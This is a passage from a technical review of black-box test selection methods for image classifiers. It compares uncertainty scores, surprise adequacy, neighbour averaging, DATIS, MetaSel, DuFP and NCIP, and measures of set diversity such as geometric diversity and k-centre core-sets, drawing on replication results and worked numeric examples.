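Their retraining experiment resembled active learning more than test selection. They started with 10,000 labelled images, kept the remaining 40,000 or 50,000 training images as a pool, and repeatedly added the 5,000 top-ranked images from the pool to the labelled set. After each addition they trained a new network from scratch and measured its accuracy on 10,000 held-out test images. They repeated the experiment three times and included random selection for comparison.

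Methods based on uncertainty and surprise improved accuracy faster than neuron coverage, which did about as well as random selection. The best methods improved accuracy up to twice as fast as random selection. For one Fashion-MNIST network, three rounds of selection by dropout variance chose 15,000 images, 30 percent of the pool, and raised accuracy by 2.2 points. This was about 73 percent of the 3-point gain that adding the whole pool would have given. The best coverage method raised accuracy by 1.5 points.

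This is encouraging for uncertainty scores in general but less so for black-box ones. The methods that worked best for retraining used maximum probability only to break ties in dropout measures, which are not black-box. But their lead over the other uncertainty measures was small. The experiment also provides little evidence about small budgets, since each batch was half the size of the initial training set.

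### The replication with random selection

Weiss and Tonella repeated the DeepGini study and fixed most of its weaknesses. They wrote their own code without consulting the original code, and replaced SVHN with IMDb, a collection of film reviews that a network sorts into positive and negative. They trained 100 separate networks for each of the four datasets. They compared DeepGini with random selection and with 38 other methods, including the other three scores.

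The experiments used corrupted images rather than adversarial ones. The corruptions, such as noise, blur, altered brightness or rotation, could plausibly occur in real use. Each dataset had an ordinary test set and a shifted one, which combined the ordinary images with corrupted ones. The table gives the APFD in percent for the three image datasets.

| Method | MNIST | MNIST, shifted | Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, shifted | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, shifted |
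|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | 98.2 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 72.4 | 70.9 | 68.9 |
| Maximum probability | 98.2 | 88.1 | 86.4 | 72.3 | 70.8 | 68.8 |
| Margin | 98.2 | 88.6 | 86.3 | 71.8 | 70.6 | 68.5 |
| Entropy | 98.2 | 87.3 | 86.0 | 72.5 | 71.0 | 69.0 |
| Surprise adequacy (distance-based) | 92.5 | 69.7 | 76.7 | 71.5 | 61.2 | 57.9 |

The replication confirms that DeepGini finds mistakes better than coverage and surprise adequacy do, but shows that it has no advantage over maximum probability, the simplest score. The four scores never differ by more than about 1.3 points, and each is the best in at least one case.

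For the retraining experiment, Weiss and Tonella divided each test set into one part for selection and another for evaluation, so that memorised labels and leftover images could not distort the results. They selected a number of images equal to 20 percent of the ordinary images in the first part. The next table shows the accuracy, in percent, before retraining and after retraining on random images, followed by each method's gain over random selection in percentage points.

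| | MNIST | MNIST, shifted | Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, shifted | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 99.15 | 93.68 | 90.15 | 72.17 | 69.16 | 64.74 |
| Accuracy after random selection | 99.15 | 95.52 | 90.12 | 75.20 | 69.42 | 65.66 |
| Gini, over random | +0.07 | +0.89 | +0.12 | +1.30 | +0.10 | +0.57 |
| Maximum probability, over random | +0.04 | +0.90 | +0.13 | +1.44 | +0.04 | +0.42 |
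| Margin, over random | +0.05 | +1.02 | +0.14 | +1.16 | +0.06 | +0.40 |
| Entropy, over random | +0.05 | +0.82 | +0.11 | +1.37 | −0.06 | +0.55 |
| Surprise adequacy (distance-based), over random | +0.04 | +0.80 | +0.11 | +1.41 | +0.05 | +0.38 |

On ordinary images, random selection barely changed the performance of the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST classifiers, and the scores beat it by about a tenth of a point or less. The results of Zhang and colleagues also show a near-tie on MNIST once the chosen images count towards the total, although the budgets and networks differ.

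On shifted images, DeepGini has a real but modest advantage over random selection. On Fashion-MNIST, it raised accuracy by 4.33 points, compared with 3.03 for random selection. The gains were 1.49 and 0.92 on CIFAR-10, and 2.73 and 1.84 on MNIST. Choosing by uncertainty thus gave roughly one and a half times the gain of choosing at random. This is much less striking than the gap between 0.96 and 0.84 in the original study, partly because of the choice of baseline. In the replication, one neuron coverage method did almost two points worse than random selection on both shifted MNIST and shifted Fashion-MNIST. Weiss and Tonella remark that every method would have looked successful without a random baseline.

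The surprise adequacy results in the last row of each table show that one score can be much better than another at finding mistakes but improve the classifier only slightly more, or no more. On shifted MNIST, surprise adequacy was far worse than DeepGini at finding mistakes, with an APFD of 69.7 against 87.8, but its retraining gain was only 0.09 points lower. On shifted Fashion-MNIST, its retraining gain was slightly higher than DeepGini's. In the statistical comparison, surprise adequacy was clearly worse than the softmax scores at finding mistakes but not distinguishable from them at retraining.

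### Why adversarial images can flatter the scores

Weiss and Tonella used different shifted images because they considered adversarial ones unfair to the competing methods. Most attacks look for the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong. Suppose the classifier's output for a picture of a 7 is 0.95 for the right class, 0.04 for "2" and 0.01 for a third class. An attack that alters the pixels step by step and stops as soon as "2" takes the lead might leave an output of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.01. This near tie raises the Gini score from 0.096 to 0.510, and any of the four scores would rank the picture near the top of the pool.

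Real mistakes need not be this close to the decision boundary, because blur in a photograph is not chosen to push the classifier just past it. On MNIST with LeNet-5, DeepGini's APFD was 99.1 percent in the original study, which used adversarial images, and 87.8 percent in the replication, which used corrupted ones. Differences in the networks and the rescaling of the measure may explain some of the drop, but Weiss and Tonella attribute it to the more realistic images.

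Other adversarial images have the opposite effect. In *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used five attacks to build pools that were half ordinary and half adversarial images. The APFD of the Gini score was 51.6 percent on Fashion-MNIST, 49.6 percent on CIFAR-10 and 50.3 percent on SVHN, no better than a random ordering. On ImageNet-100, which has larger photographs in 100 classes, it was 84.3 percent. They do not explain why the score failed on the small images, but the attack settings are a plausible cause. An attack that stops when the prediction flips leaves the top two classes nearly tied, while one that keeps altering the image up to a fixed limit can make the network confident in the wrong class.

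Uncertainty scores can look nearly perfect or useless on adversarial pools, depending on how the researchers generated the images. Neither result is good evidence of how well the scores work on unmodified images.

### Why the four scores are hard to tell apart

Weiss and Tonella compared all 39 methods in pairs with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one method beats another consistently across the 100 runs. They found no significant differences among the softmax scores, either in finding mistakes or in retraining, and the effect sizes were negligible. To limit false positives, they multiplied each p-value by 741, the number of pairs, which makes small differences harder to detect. The negligible effect sizes are therefore stronger evidence than the lack of significance that the scores perform similarly.

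The overlap between the rankings explains much of the result for finding mistakes, since APFD depends on the order of the whole pool and the scores agree about most of it. Retraining results are also affected by the randomness of training. The film reviews have only two classes, so all four scores rank them identically and have the same APFD, 73.52 percent on ordinary reviews and 68.93 percent on shifted ones. Randomness alone therefore accounts for the differences in their retraining gains over random selection on ordinary reviews, which were 0.17 points for Gini, 0.29 for maximum probability, 0.22 for margin and 0.18 for entropy.

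The four scores should have selected the same reviews, so the spread of 0.12 points almost certainly comes from the retraining itself, even after 100 repetitions. This spread is a rough estimate of the noise in the image results, though the image networks may be more or less noisy than the text network. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the best and worst of the four scores differ by 0.16 points, little more than the noise, and DeepGini's lead of 0.10 points over random selection is smaller than the noise. On shifted images, the gains over random selection, from 0.40 to 1.44 points, are well above the noise, but the four scores differ by at most 0.28 points, which is not enough to justify preferring one of them.

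### Results from 2025 and 2026

Two recent comparisons reach similar conclusions, although both measured only how well the methods find mistakes. Li and colleagues tested the four scores on four image datasets and two text datasets, each with ordinary, corrupted and adversarial data. The four scores were never more than 1.4 points of APFD apart, and the Gini score and maximum probability never differed by more than about 0.05. The largest gap was on corrupted ImageNet-100 images, where entropy had the lowest APFD, 85.0 against 86.3 for margin. Entropy had the highest APFD on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. It may do relatively worse on ImageNet-100 because a hundred classes allow more small probabilities.

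In the same experiments, all four scores ordered corrupted Fashion-MNIST images only slightly better than random, each with an APFD of about 54.75 percent. Li and colleagues propose a method that also measures how far an image lies from the training images of the predicted class. It beat all four scores in every setting, by about 6 percent on average, but it is not black-box because it needs the training set and the network's inner features.

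In *MetaSel*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2025) studied 68 image classifiers that they had fine-tuned on corrupted images, which is closer to how developers adapt a network to new conditions. Two of the methods they compared use an uncertainty score. One averages an image's predicted probabilities with those of similar images, and the other combines the score with the disagreement among several separately trained networks. Both methods gave such similar results with Gini, maximum probability and margin that the researchers reported only the Gini version.

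The additions that methods made to the score made a bigger difference. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues identified the strongest competitor to their own method in each of 92 combinations of dataset, corruption and budget. A plain Gini, maximum probability or margin score was the strongest competitor in only six, all on MNIST. The method with the extra networks was the strongest in 43, and a method that compares each image with labelled training images was the strongest in 27.

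## Images that uncertainty scores misjudge

An uncertainty score depends only on the predicted probabilities, so two images with the same output get the same score, even if the classifier is right about one and wrong about the other, or if labelling only one of them would improve the classifier.

### Confident mistakes

A classifier with the classes 7, 2 and 1 might output the probabilities (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) both for a seven with a crossbar and for a clearly written 2. Both images have a Gini score of 0.039, so labelling the 200 highest-scoring images out of 10,000 will include neither. *In Defense of Simple Techniques for Neural Network Test Case Selection* (Bao, Sha and colleagues, 2023) shows real cases from a CIFAR-10 classifier, which predicted "bird" for a horse, "cat" for a truck and "truck" for a dog, each with a probability of 99 percent.

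The damage is worse when the mistake is systematic. If the pool contains 100 crossed sevens and the classifier confidently classifies them all as 2s, selection by uncertainty picks none of them for labelling, whereas random selection would pick two on average.

### Uncertain images with little to teach

The classifier can also be right but unsure. An ordinary image of a seven with the output (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) has a Gini score of 0.51, which puts it near the top of the list, but its label only confirms the prediction. The CIFAR-10 classifier that mistook a horse for a bird correctly classified another horse and an airplane with a top probability of only 32 percent.

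Such a label corrects no error, but it can still be useful in training. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss, a training step raises the raw output of the labelled class in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is that class's predicted probability, and lowers the raw output of each other class in proportion to that class's probability. For the label "7", $1 - p$ is 0.50 for the uncertain seven, 0.01 for a seven that the classifier recognises with probability 0.99, and 0.99 for the crossed seven that it mistakes for a 2.

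Some images are ambiguous even to people. A scrawl that half of all readers take for a 7 and half for a 2 could also get the output (0.50, 0.49, 0.01), and here that uncertainty is correct. The label "7" pushes the raw output for 7 up by 0.50 and the label "2" pushes it down by 0.50, so averaged over labellers the classifier learns almost nothing from the scrawl. With a single label, the direction of the push depends on who read the image. The scrawl also stays uncertain however good the classifier becomes, so ambiguous images probably take up more of the top of the ranking as accuracy rises.

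Li and colleagues note that several people usually check each label, and that a disputed image is likely to take them longer. Their comparison includes RTS, a method meant to remove noisy images by comparing the pool with the training set. RTS had the highest APFD on corrupted Fashion-MNIST images, 58.9 against 54.8 for the Gini score, but was six points lower than the Gini score on ordinary ones.

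An image may also belong to none of the classifier's classes, such as a letter A in a pool for a digit classifier. If the classifier outputs (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), the letter goes to the top of the ranking, and the labeller has no correct class to record. If it outputs (0.97, 0.02, 0.01), nobody looks at the letter. Bao and colleagues left such images out of their experiments because no prediction for them could be correct, but a pool collected from a camera or a website is likely to contain some.

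### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that predictions with a top probability of 0.9, for instance, are right nine times in ten. Calibration describes groups of predictions, so a single confident mistake does not show that a classifier is badly calibrated. If a well-calibrated classifier gives 8,000 digits a top probability of 0.99, about 80 of those predictions are wrong, and selecting a small number of images by uncertainty will miss them.

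A badly calibrated classifier can still rank images correctly by uncertainty. For example, a classifier that is right 90 percent of the time when its output is 0.99, and 70 percent of the time when its output is 0.90, is overconfident but still puts those images in the right order. The ranking suffers when the classifier is overconfident about some images and not about others.

Uncertainty scores can easily misjudge images if the classifier has had too little training. It might output probabilities like (0.36, 0.33, 0.31) for most of the pool, so tiny differences decide the ranking. *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) argues that uncertainty indicates mistakes only if the model is well trained.

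The figures that Bao and colleagues report support this only in part. On the rescaled APFD, the Gini score reached 0.96 for an MNIST classifier with 96 percent accuracy, but only 0.76 for a classifier with 55 percent accuracy on STL-10, a set of photographs with just 5,000 training images. However, the photographs are also harder to classify than the digits. On SVHN, where they trained several classifiers on different samples of the data, the Gini score reached 0.90 for one with 94 percent accuracy and 0.92 for one with 82 percent, so lower accuracy alone does not necessarily worsen the ranking.

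A common way to improve calibration is to divide the raw outputs by a constant $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}$$

Developers choose the temperature $T$ using some labelled images. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even and one below 1 makes them more extreme, but the predicted class stays the same. A tester who has only the probabilities can get the same result by raising each one to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to add up to 1, so this repair needs only black-box access.

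With two classes, rescaling cannot change the ranking. Let $d$ be the gap between the two raw outputs. The top probability is

$$p_{(1)}(T) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

which rises with $d$ at every temperature. The image with the smaller gap is always the more uncertain one.

With more than two classes, the top probability depends on the gaps between the largest logit and all the others, and the temperature changes how much each gap matters. Here are two images at two temperatures.

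| Image | Raw outputs | Probabilities at $T = 1$ | Probabilities at $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | (4, 3, −4) | (0.731, 0.269, 0.000) | (0.615, 0.373, 0.011) |
| E | (4, 2, 2) | (0.787, 0.107, 0.107) | (0.576, 0.212, 0.212) |

By maximum probability, D is more uncertain than E at $T = 1$, but the order reverses at a temperature of about 1.46, so E is more uncertain at $T = 2$. D has one class close behind its top class, while E has two that are further behind and gain probability as the temperature rises. The ratio of the top two probabilities is $e^{d/T}$, where $d$ is here the gap between the top two raw outputs, so ranking images by that ratio gives the same order at every temperature.

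No temperature can separate the crossed seven from the real 2, because images with identical outputs stay tied however one rescales them.

### Pools built from misleading images

Hu and colleagues measured how much damage misleading images can do. They used ten classifiers, two each for MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) and a set of traffic signs in 43 classes. A genetic algorithm changed an image's contrast, brightness, blur and noise within a fixed limit, kept the most promising versions and repeated this for up to 200 rounds.

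For the datasets with ten classes, Hu and colleagues counted a correctly classified image as uncertain if its top probability was at most 0.5 and at most 0.01 above that of the second class. They counted an image as a confident mistake if a wrong class had a probability above 0.95. They then added images of one kind or the other to the ordinary pool, as many as they could label, which was 10 percent of the pool.

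For retraining, they split each mixed pool in half, selected images from one half, and trained the classifier for a few more epochs on these and the old training images. They measured accuracy on the other half. The table gives averages over the ten classifiers. The share found is the number of mispredictions found divided by the most that the budget allowed, and the gains are in percentage points.

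| Method | Share found, ordinary pool | Share found, uncertain correct images added | Share found, confident mistakes added | Gain, ordinary pool | Gain, uncertain correct images added | Gain, confident mistakes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.18 | +1.62 | −0.97 | +0.54 |
| Gini | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.45 | +4.04 | +0.29 | +2.29 |
| Maximum probability | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.45 | +3.91 | +0.40 | +2.28 |
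| Surprise adequacy (distance-based) | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.18 | +2.32 | −1.30 | +0.32 |

When the pool included images that the classifier got right but was uncertain about, the Gini score was no better than random selection at finding mistakes, and maximum probability was worse. This is close to a worst case, because there were enough of these images to use up the entire budget. The Gini score still improved the classifier by about 1.3 points more than random selection did. Most of the images it chose were already classified correctly, so this lead cannot come from finding more mistakes.

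Retraining lowered accuracy in 55 of the 90 combinations of method and classifier in these pools, counting random selection as a method. Hu and colleagues conclude that correctly classified images with high uncertainty harm retraining, but the design of the test probably explains part of the drop. The evaluation half also contained images that the original classifier only narrowly got right, and almost any change to the weights will make it misclassify some of them. Random selection also lost almost a point of accuracy.

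Selection by the Gini score found none of the added confident mistakes for any of the ten classifiers, while random selection found about 9 percent. The Gini score's overall share of mistakes found also fell, partly because the share was now taken of a larger number. LeNet-5 mispredicted 113 of the ordinary MNIST images, and the Gini score found 95 percent of those, or about 107. After Hu and colleagues added 1,000 confident mistakes, the most that could be found within the budget rose from 113 to 1,000. The new share of 11 percent therefore still means about 110 images, so the Gini score was as good as before at finding ordinary mistakes.

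Hu and colleagues recommend combining the output probabilities with features of the image, and checking the pool for images unlike the training data before retraining.

### What the proposed repairs need

The fixes below all add information that the output for a single image lacks. Most require more access than a black-box tester has, and few researchers have checked whether they improve retraining.

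| Repair | What it needs besides the pool and the outputs | Black-box? | Retraining gain measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over neighbouring images | A feature extractor | Yes, if the extractor is separate from the classifier | Not by Bao and colleagues |
| Distance to training data (DATIS) | Labelled training set, inner features | No | Not by Li and colleagues or Abbasishahkoo and colleagues |
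| Second model trained on known mistakes (TestRank) | Thousands of labelled images | Arguably | Yes, by Hu and colleagues |
| Comparison with the original model (MetaSel) | Both models, gradients, labelled images | No | No |
| Ambiguity joined with atypicality (DuFP) | Labelled training set, inner features | No | No |
| Comparison of checkpoints (NCIP) | Copies of the network saved during training | No | Yes |

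### Averaging over neighbouring images

Bao and colleagues noticed that when a classifier is confidently wrong about an image, its outputs for similar images are often quite different. The five nearest neighbours of the horse that the classifier took for a bird were all horses, and it recognised each with a probability of at least 99 percent. Their method turns each pool image into a feature vector and finds its ten nearest neighbours in the pool. It averages the neighbours' predicted probabilities, mixes the result equally with the image's own probabilities, and computes any of the usual scores from the mixture.

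If the horse's output is 0.99 for "bird" and 0.01 for "horse", and its neighbours average 0.01 and 0.99, the mixture is (0.50, 0.50) and the Gini score rises from 0.02 to 0.50. The airplane with a top probability of 0.32 had neighbours averaging about 0.98 for "airplane", so its top probability rises to about 0.65 and it drops down the ranking. The method doesn't help when the classifier makes the same mistake on the neighbours. For example, a crossed seven stays at the bottom of the ranking if the classifier confidently predicts 2 for both it and the crossed sevens around it.

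The black-box version takes its features from a separate network trained without labels. On ordinary images it raised the average APFD of the four scores by about 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 6 on STL-10, but by less than 2 points on the other three datasets. It did worse than the plain scores on corrupted Fashion-MNIST images. On adversarial images for one SVHN classifier, it lowered the APFD of the Gini score from 66.6 to 45.5, worse than a random ordering.

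Li and colleagues tested neighbour averaging on ordinary images. It scored 3 points below the plain Gini score on Fashion-MNIST, more than 1 point below on CIFAR-10, and about the same on SVHN and ImageNet-100. Averaging may mainly help weak classifiers, since Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier was 80 percent accurate, while those of Bao and colleagues were 66 to 70 percent accurate.

### Distance to training data

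DATIS, which Abbasishahkoo and colleagues describe and use as a baseline, scores an image using the labels of similar training images instead of the predicted probabilities. It finds the nearest training images in the classifier's feature space and gives them weights that shrink with distance and add up to 1. A class's support is the total weight of the neighbours with that label. The score is the support for the other class with the most support, divided by the support for the predicted class. If three neighbours have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the labels 7, 7 and 2, a prediction of 2 scores $0.8/0.2 = 4$ and a prediction of 7 scores $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$.

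Making the weights add up to 1 discards the absolute distance. If the nearest training images to a letter A are all fours, and the classifier predicts 4, the score is zero no matter how far away those fours are. In tests by Li and colleagues, a version of DATIS without its step for removing redundant images had a lower APFD than the Gini score on all four ordinary image datasets, by 1 to 7 points. This version of DATIS was the best method on one of the two ordinary text datasets.

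### A second model that predicts mistakes

TestRank trains a separate model to recognise the classifier's mistakes. It starts with labelled images, on which the classifier's predictions can be checked, and links every image to its nearest neighbours in a graph. A network trained on this graph summarises what is known about each image's neighbourhood. A small classifier then combines this summary with the original classifier's outputs to estimate the probability of a mistake.

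TestRank can work without the classifier's weights, but it needs many labels. Bao and colleagues gave it 7,800 labelled images for most datasets, 39 times the budget of 200 in the running example, and anyone with that many new labels could train on them instead. It is also unclear how well TestRank works. In Bao and colleagues' tests, it ordered CIFAR-10 images better than the Gini score, with an average APFD of 74.2 against 69.5. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, it found no more than a fifth of the CIFAR-10 mistakes it could have found, against more than half for the Gini score. Its average retraining gain on ordinary pools was 1.35 points, less than the 1.62 from random selection.

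The method with extra networks in the comparison by Abbasishahkoo and colleagues also uses a second model, a logistic regression, to estimate the probability of a mistake from the uncertainty score and the number of extra networks that disagree. The extra networks are copies of the classifier trained from different random starting weights. The method does not depend on the neighbours, but it is not black-box because training the copies requires the training set.

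### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues designed MetaSel for a classifier that developers have fine-tuned on a small set of labelled images from a new setting. They expect mistakes to be common where fine-tuning changed the prediction. Suppose the original model outputs (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) for an image and the fine-tuned model outputs (0.05, 0.93, 0.02). The Gini score computed from the second output alone is only 0.13, even though the two models predict different classes.

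MetaSel is a small neural network trained to predict whether the fine-tuned model is wrong about an image. For each image, it receives the raw outputs of both models, the difference between them, and whether the two predicted classes match. It also receives a score from each model for how typical the image is of that model's training data, which requires gradients to compute. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues train MetaSel on the labelled images used for fine-tuning and on old test images that resemble the new setting.

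For budgets of 1 to 10 percent of the pool, the average share of mistakes that MetaSel found was 28 to 56 percent higher than for the methods that most often came second. The comparison included surprise adequacy, the uncertainty scores and both kinds of second model. A tester with access to the outputs of both versions could compare them without the rest of MetaSel. *RiskBlend* uses a similar signal for tables of data, but how well comparing outputs would work alone on images is an open question.

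### Joining ambiguity with atypicality

An image can be hard to classify because it lies between two classes or because it lies far from all of them. Li and colleagues call these properties ambiguity and atypicality, and their method, DuFP, measures both. It records the feature vectors of all the training images from the layer before the classifier's output and groups them by class. For each pool image, it then computes the distance $r_c$ to the $k$-th nearest training image of each class $c$, using a larger $k$ for larger classes.

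Let $\hat{c}$ be the predicted class and $c^*$ its strongest competitor. If the classes are equally large, the two scores are

$$\text{ambiguity} = \left(\frac{r_{\hat{c}}}{r_{c^*}}\right)^d, \qquad \text{atypicality} \propto r_{\hat{c}}^{\,d}$$

where $d$ is the number of features. DuFP takes the logarithm of each, rescales it to run from 0 to 1 across the pool, and adds them with weights of 0.8 for ambiguity and 0.2 for atypicality. A digit at distances of 0.2 and 0.3 from the two classes and a letter at distances of 0.8 and 1.2 are equally ambiguous, since both ratios are two thirds, but the letter is more atypical and ranks higher.

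On ordinary and corrupted images, DuFP's APFD was 0.3 to 3.5 points above that of the best of the four softmax scores. On adversarial images it was about 15 points higher for Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, and these cases account for much of its average lead. The weight of 0.2 on atypicality did not suit every dataset. Li and colleagues lowered it to 0.01 for ImageNet-100, so atypicality hardly counted there.

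### Comparing saved checkpoints

*Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* presents NCIP, a method that ranks images higher if their predictions changed late in training. For each of 30 selected checkpoints, NCIP computes half the sum of the absolute differences between that checkpoint's probabilities and the final ones. If the final output is (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and an earlier one was (0.20, 0.70, 0.10), the result is 0.78. NCIP averages these results, puts the average and the final margin score on the same scale, and adds them. An image with a confident prediction can therefore still rank high if the network reached that prediction late.

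The researchers also tested retraining. They fine-tuned each classifier on the top 20 percent of the ranking, measured accuracy on held-out images, and averaged the results of five runs. They report accuracy 1.52 to 5.94 percent higher than with the competing methods, which included the uncertainty scores and neighbour averaging. However, 20 percent of the pool is a lot to label. In the running example, it would mean 2,000 labels instead of 200.

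## Measuring how varied a set of images is

An uncertainty score rates each image on its own, so the top 200 images can be near-copies of one another. Suppose a dashboard camera records perhaps 180 almost identical pictures of a road sign half covered in snow while the car waits at a junction. All of them get almost the same Gini score, and if that score is high, the labellers spend most of their budget on one sign. Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019) also warn, in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, that a batch selected only by uncertainty in active learning can consist of nearly identical examples.

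A method can pick similar images even when it knows where the classifier is wrong. In *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sener and Savarese (2017) tested a method that used the true labels of the whole pool, which are not available in practice. It picked images with a probability proportional to the classifier's loss, which is large when the classifier gives the right class a low probability. Random selection still did better. On a two-dimensional map of the CIFAR images, the 1,000 images picked by loss left large areas empty, and Sener and Savarese attribute the method's poor performance to the similarity of the images within each batch.

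A diversity measure therefore scores the whole set. A picture of the snowy sign adds a lot of variety to a set, but almost none if the set already has one, so images can't be ranked by fixed individual scores. A selection method has to compare whole sets or build one up image by image.

### Turning images into vectors

Comparing images pixel by pixel works badly, because shifting a digit slightly to the left changes many pixels but not the digit. Most measures compare feature vectors instead. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, an earlier paper from the group that developed DeepGD, extracts features with VGG-16. The features are the activations just after the last of the network's 13 convolutional layers, before its three fully connected layers. VGG-16 was built for colour photographs of a certain size, so small grey digits need preparation, such as enlarging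 them and copying the grey channel three times.

The result is a table with one row per image and one column per feature. The group then rescales each column so that its smallest value becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. For example, values of 2, 5 and 8 become 0, 0.5 and 1. Otherwise, a feature with values in the hundreds would outweigh the others. Taking the smallest and largest values from the whole pool is safest, because if each candidate set had its own scale, the tiny differences among 180 pictures of one sign would stretch to fill the range from 0 to 1.

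### Geometric diversity

Let $V$ be the rescaled table for a set $S$ of images. The geometric diversity of the set is

$$G(S) = \det(V V^{\mathsf T})$$

The matrix $VV^{\mathsf T}$ has one row and one column per image, and each entry is the dot product of two feature vectors. For two images with vectors $a$ and $b$, its determinant is $(a \cdot a)(b \cdot b) - (a \cdot b)^2$. Here are three pairs of images, with two features per image.

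| First image | Second image | Dot product | Geometric diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

For two images, the determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram whose sides are their vectors. For more images, it is the squared volume of the corresponding box. Adding an image multiplies the determinant by the squared distance from its vector to the space spanned by the earlier vectors. In the second row, (0.8, 0.6) is 0.6 away from the line spanned by (1, 0), so the determinant is 0.6² = 0.36.

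The score depends on the length of the vectors as well as their direction. The vectors (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) differ in direction as much as the pair in the last row, but their score is only 0.0001. An image with low values on most features therefore adds little to the score, even if no other image in the set resembles it.

Under the multiplication rule, one pair of exact duplicates gives the whole set a score of zero, however varied the other 198 images are, because a duplicate lies at distance zero from the space that the others span. The group therefore removes duplicates first. A set with more images than features also scores zero, because the extra images must lie in the space that the others span. In two dimensions, for example, a third vector always lies in the plane of the first two. VGG-16 gave 512 features per image in part of the group's work, which would limit a set to 512 images.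 For larger sets, the group recommends taking the features from a layer that has more of them.

Multiplying hundreds of factors can also produce a number too large for a computer to store, so the group compares logarithms of the determinant. Aghababaeyan and colleagues' DeepGD paper shows two sets of four MNIST digits, with scores of 13.20 for the more similar set and 18.28 for the more varied one. If these are natural logarithms, the second determinant is about 160 times the first. Scores are comparable only between sets of the same size, since each extra image adds another factor.

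### Standard deviation and compression

The standard-deviation measure is simpler. It computes the standard deviation of each feature over the set and takes the length of the resulting vector. The three pairs in the table above score 0, 0.32 and 0.71, in the same order as before.

Standard deviation measures distance from the average, so it can score a set with duplicates higher than a more varied one. For example, four images with a single feature have a standard deviation of 0.5 if their values are 0, 0, 1 and 1, but only about 0.37 if the values are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Geometric diversity would give any set with such duplicates a score of zero.

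Compression distance rests on the idea that a file of similar items compresses well. Let $C(S)$ be the length of the whole set after compression. The basic version is

$$\frac{C(S) - \min_{s} C(s)}{\max_{s} C(S \setminus \{s\})}$$

where $s$ runs over the images in the set. If two images compress to 1,000 bytes each and to 1,050 bytes together, the distance is $50/1000 = 0.05$. If they compress to 2,000 bytes together, it is 1. The full measure takes the maximum over the set and its subsets.

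The group tested all three measures on sets of known variety. They drew 20 sets of 100 images from a single class, then replaced images so that each set covered two classes equally, then three, and so on up to ten. Geometric diversity rose at every step. The standard-deviation measure mostly rose, but dipped slightly at seven classes on MNIST and from nine to ten on CIFAR-10. Compression distance stayed between about 0.990 and 0.991 and took roughly an hour per set, so the group dropped it.

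The formula gives those values when the compressor finds almost nothing in common between the images. If 100 images each take $c$ bytes and share nothing, the distance is $(100c - c)/99c = 1$. The compressor apparently could not detect that 100 deer resemble one another, at least not from their feature vectors, and raw MNIST pixels worked no better. The test is fairly easy because it counts only classes, so it does not show whether a measure can tell 100 varied sevens from 100 similar ones.

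### Covering the pool

The three measures so far look only at the chosen images. Sener and Savarese also consider the images left behind, and want none of them to be far from a labelled one. They call the chosen images a core-set, a small set that can stand in for the whole. If $L$ is the set of images that already have labels and $\Delta$ is the distance between feature vectors, they look for the set $S$ that solves

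$$\min_{S} \; \max_{i} \; \min_{j \in S \cup L} \Delta(x_i, x_j)$$

This is the k-centre problem. Finding the exact answer is hard in general, but a greedy method gets within a factor of two of the best possible. It repeatedly adds the image that is farthest from its nearest labelled or chosen image. Suppose six images have the feature values 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, the budget is two, and the method starts with 0. It then picks 10, which leaves the images at 2 and 8 at a distance of 2 from the nearest chosen image. The best choice is 1 and 9, which leaves no image more than 1 away.

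Sener and Savarese justify the method with a theorem. If every pool image lies within a distance $\delta$ of a labelled image and the network has zero loss on the labelled images, its average loss on the pool is at most a constant times $\delta$, plus a term that shrinks as the pool grows. By this reasoning, a new label helps only if it reduces $\delta$. However, training rarely reaches exactly zero loss, and the proof does not cover cross-entropy, which they used in their experiments. The constant also grows with the number of classes, which they give as the reason the method did less well on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

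A single odd image can determine the largest distance, so a letter A in a pool of digits is likely to be among the first picks. Sener and Savarese add a version that may leave one in 10,000 images uncovered, which would not help much with a pool of 10,000 that contains dozens of letters. Maximizing geometric diversity also tends to select odd images, because adding an image unlike all the others usually multiplies the determinant by a large factor.

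The two approaches do not give high scores to the same sets. Ash and colleagues compared batches from several methods by their determinants, using vectors derived from the classifier's gradients, and found that the greedy k-centre batches were less diverse by this measure than the others.

### Which measures are black-box

None of these measures uses the predicted probabilities, so whether they are black-box depends only on where the features come from.

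| Measure | Source of the features | Black-box? |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | VGG-16 | Yes |
| Standard deviation | VGG-16 | Yes |
| Compression distance | VGG-16 or raw pixels | Yes |
| k-centre (core-set) | The classifier's last fully connected layer | Not as published |

Replacing the classifier's own layer with VGG-16 would make the k-centre method black-box, but the tester would still lack the 60,000 training images that belong in $L$. The method would then spread the 200 new images over the whole pool, including regions the training set already covers well.

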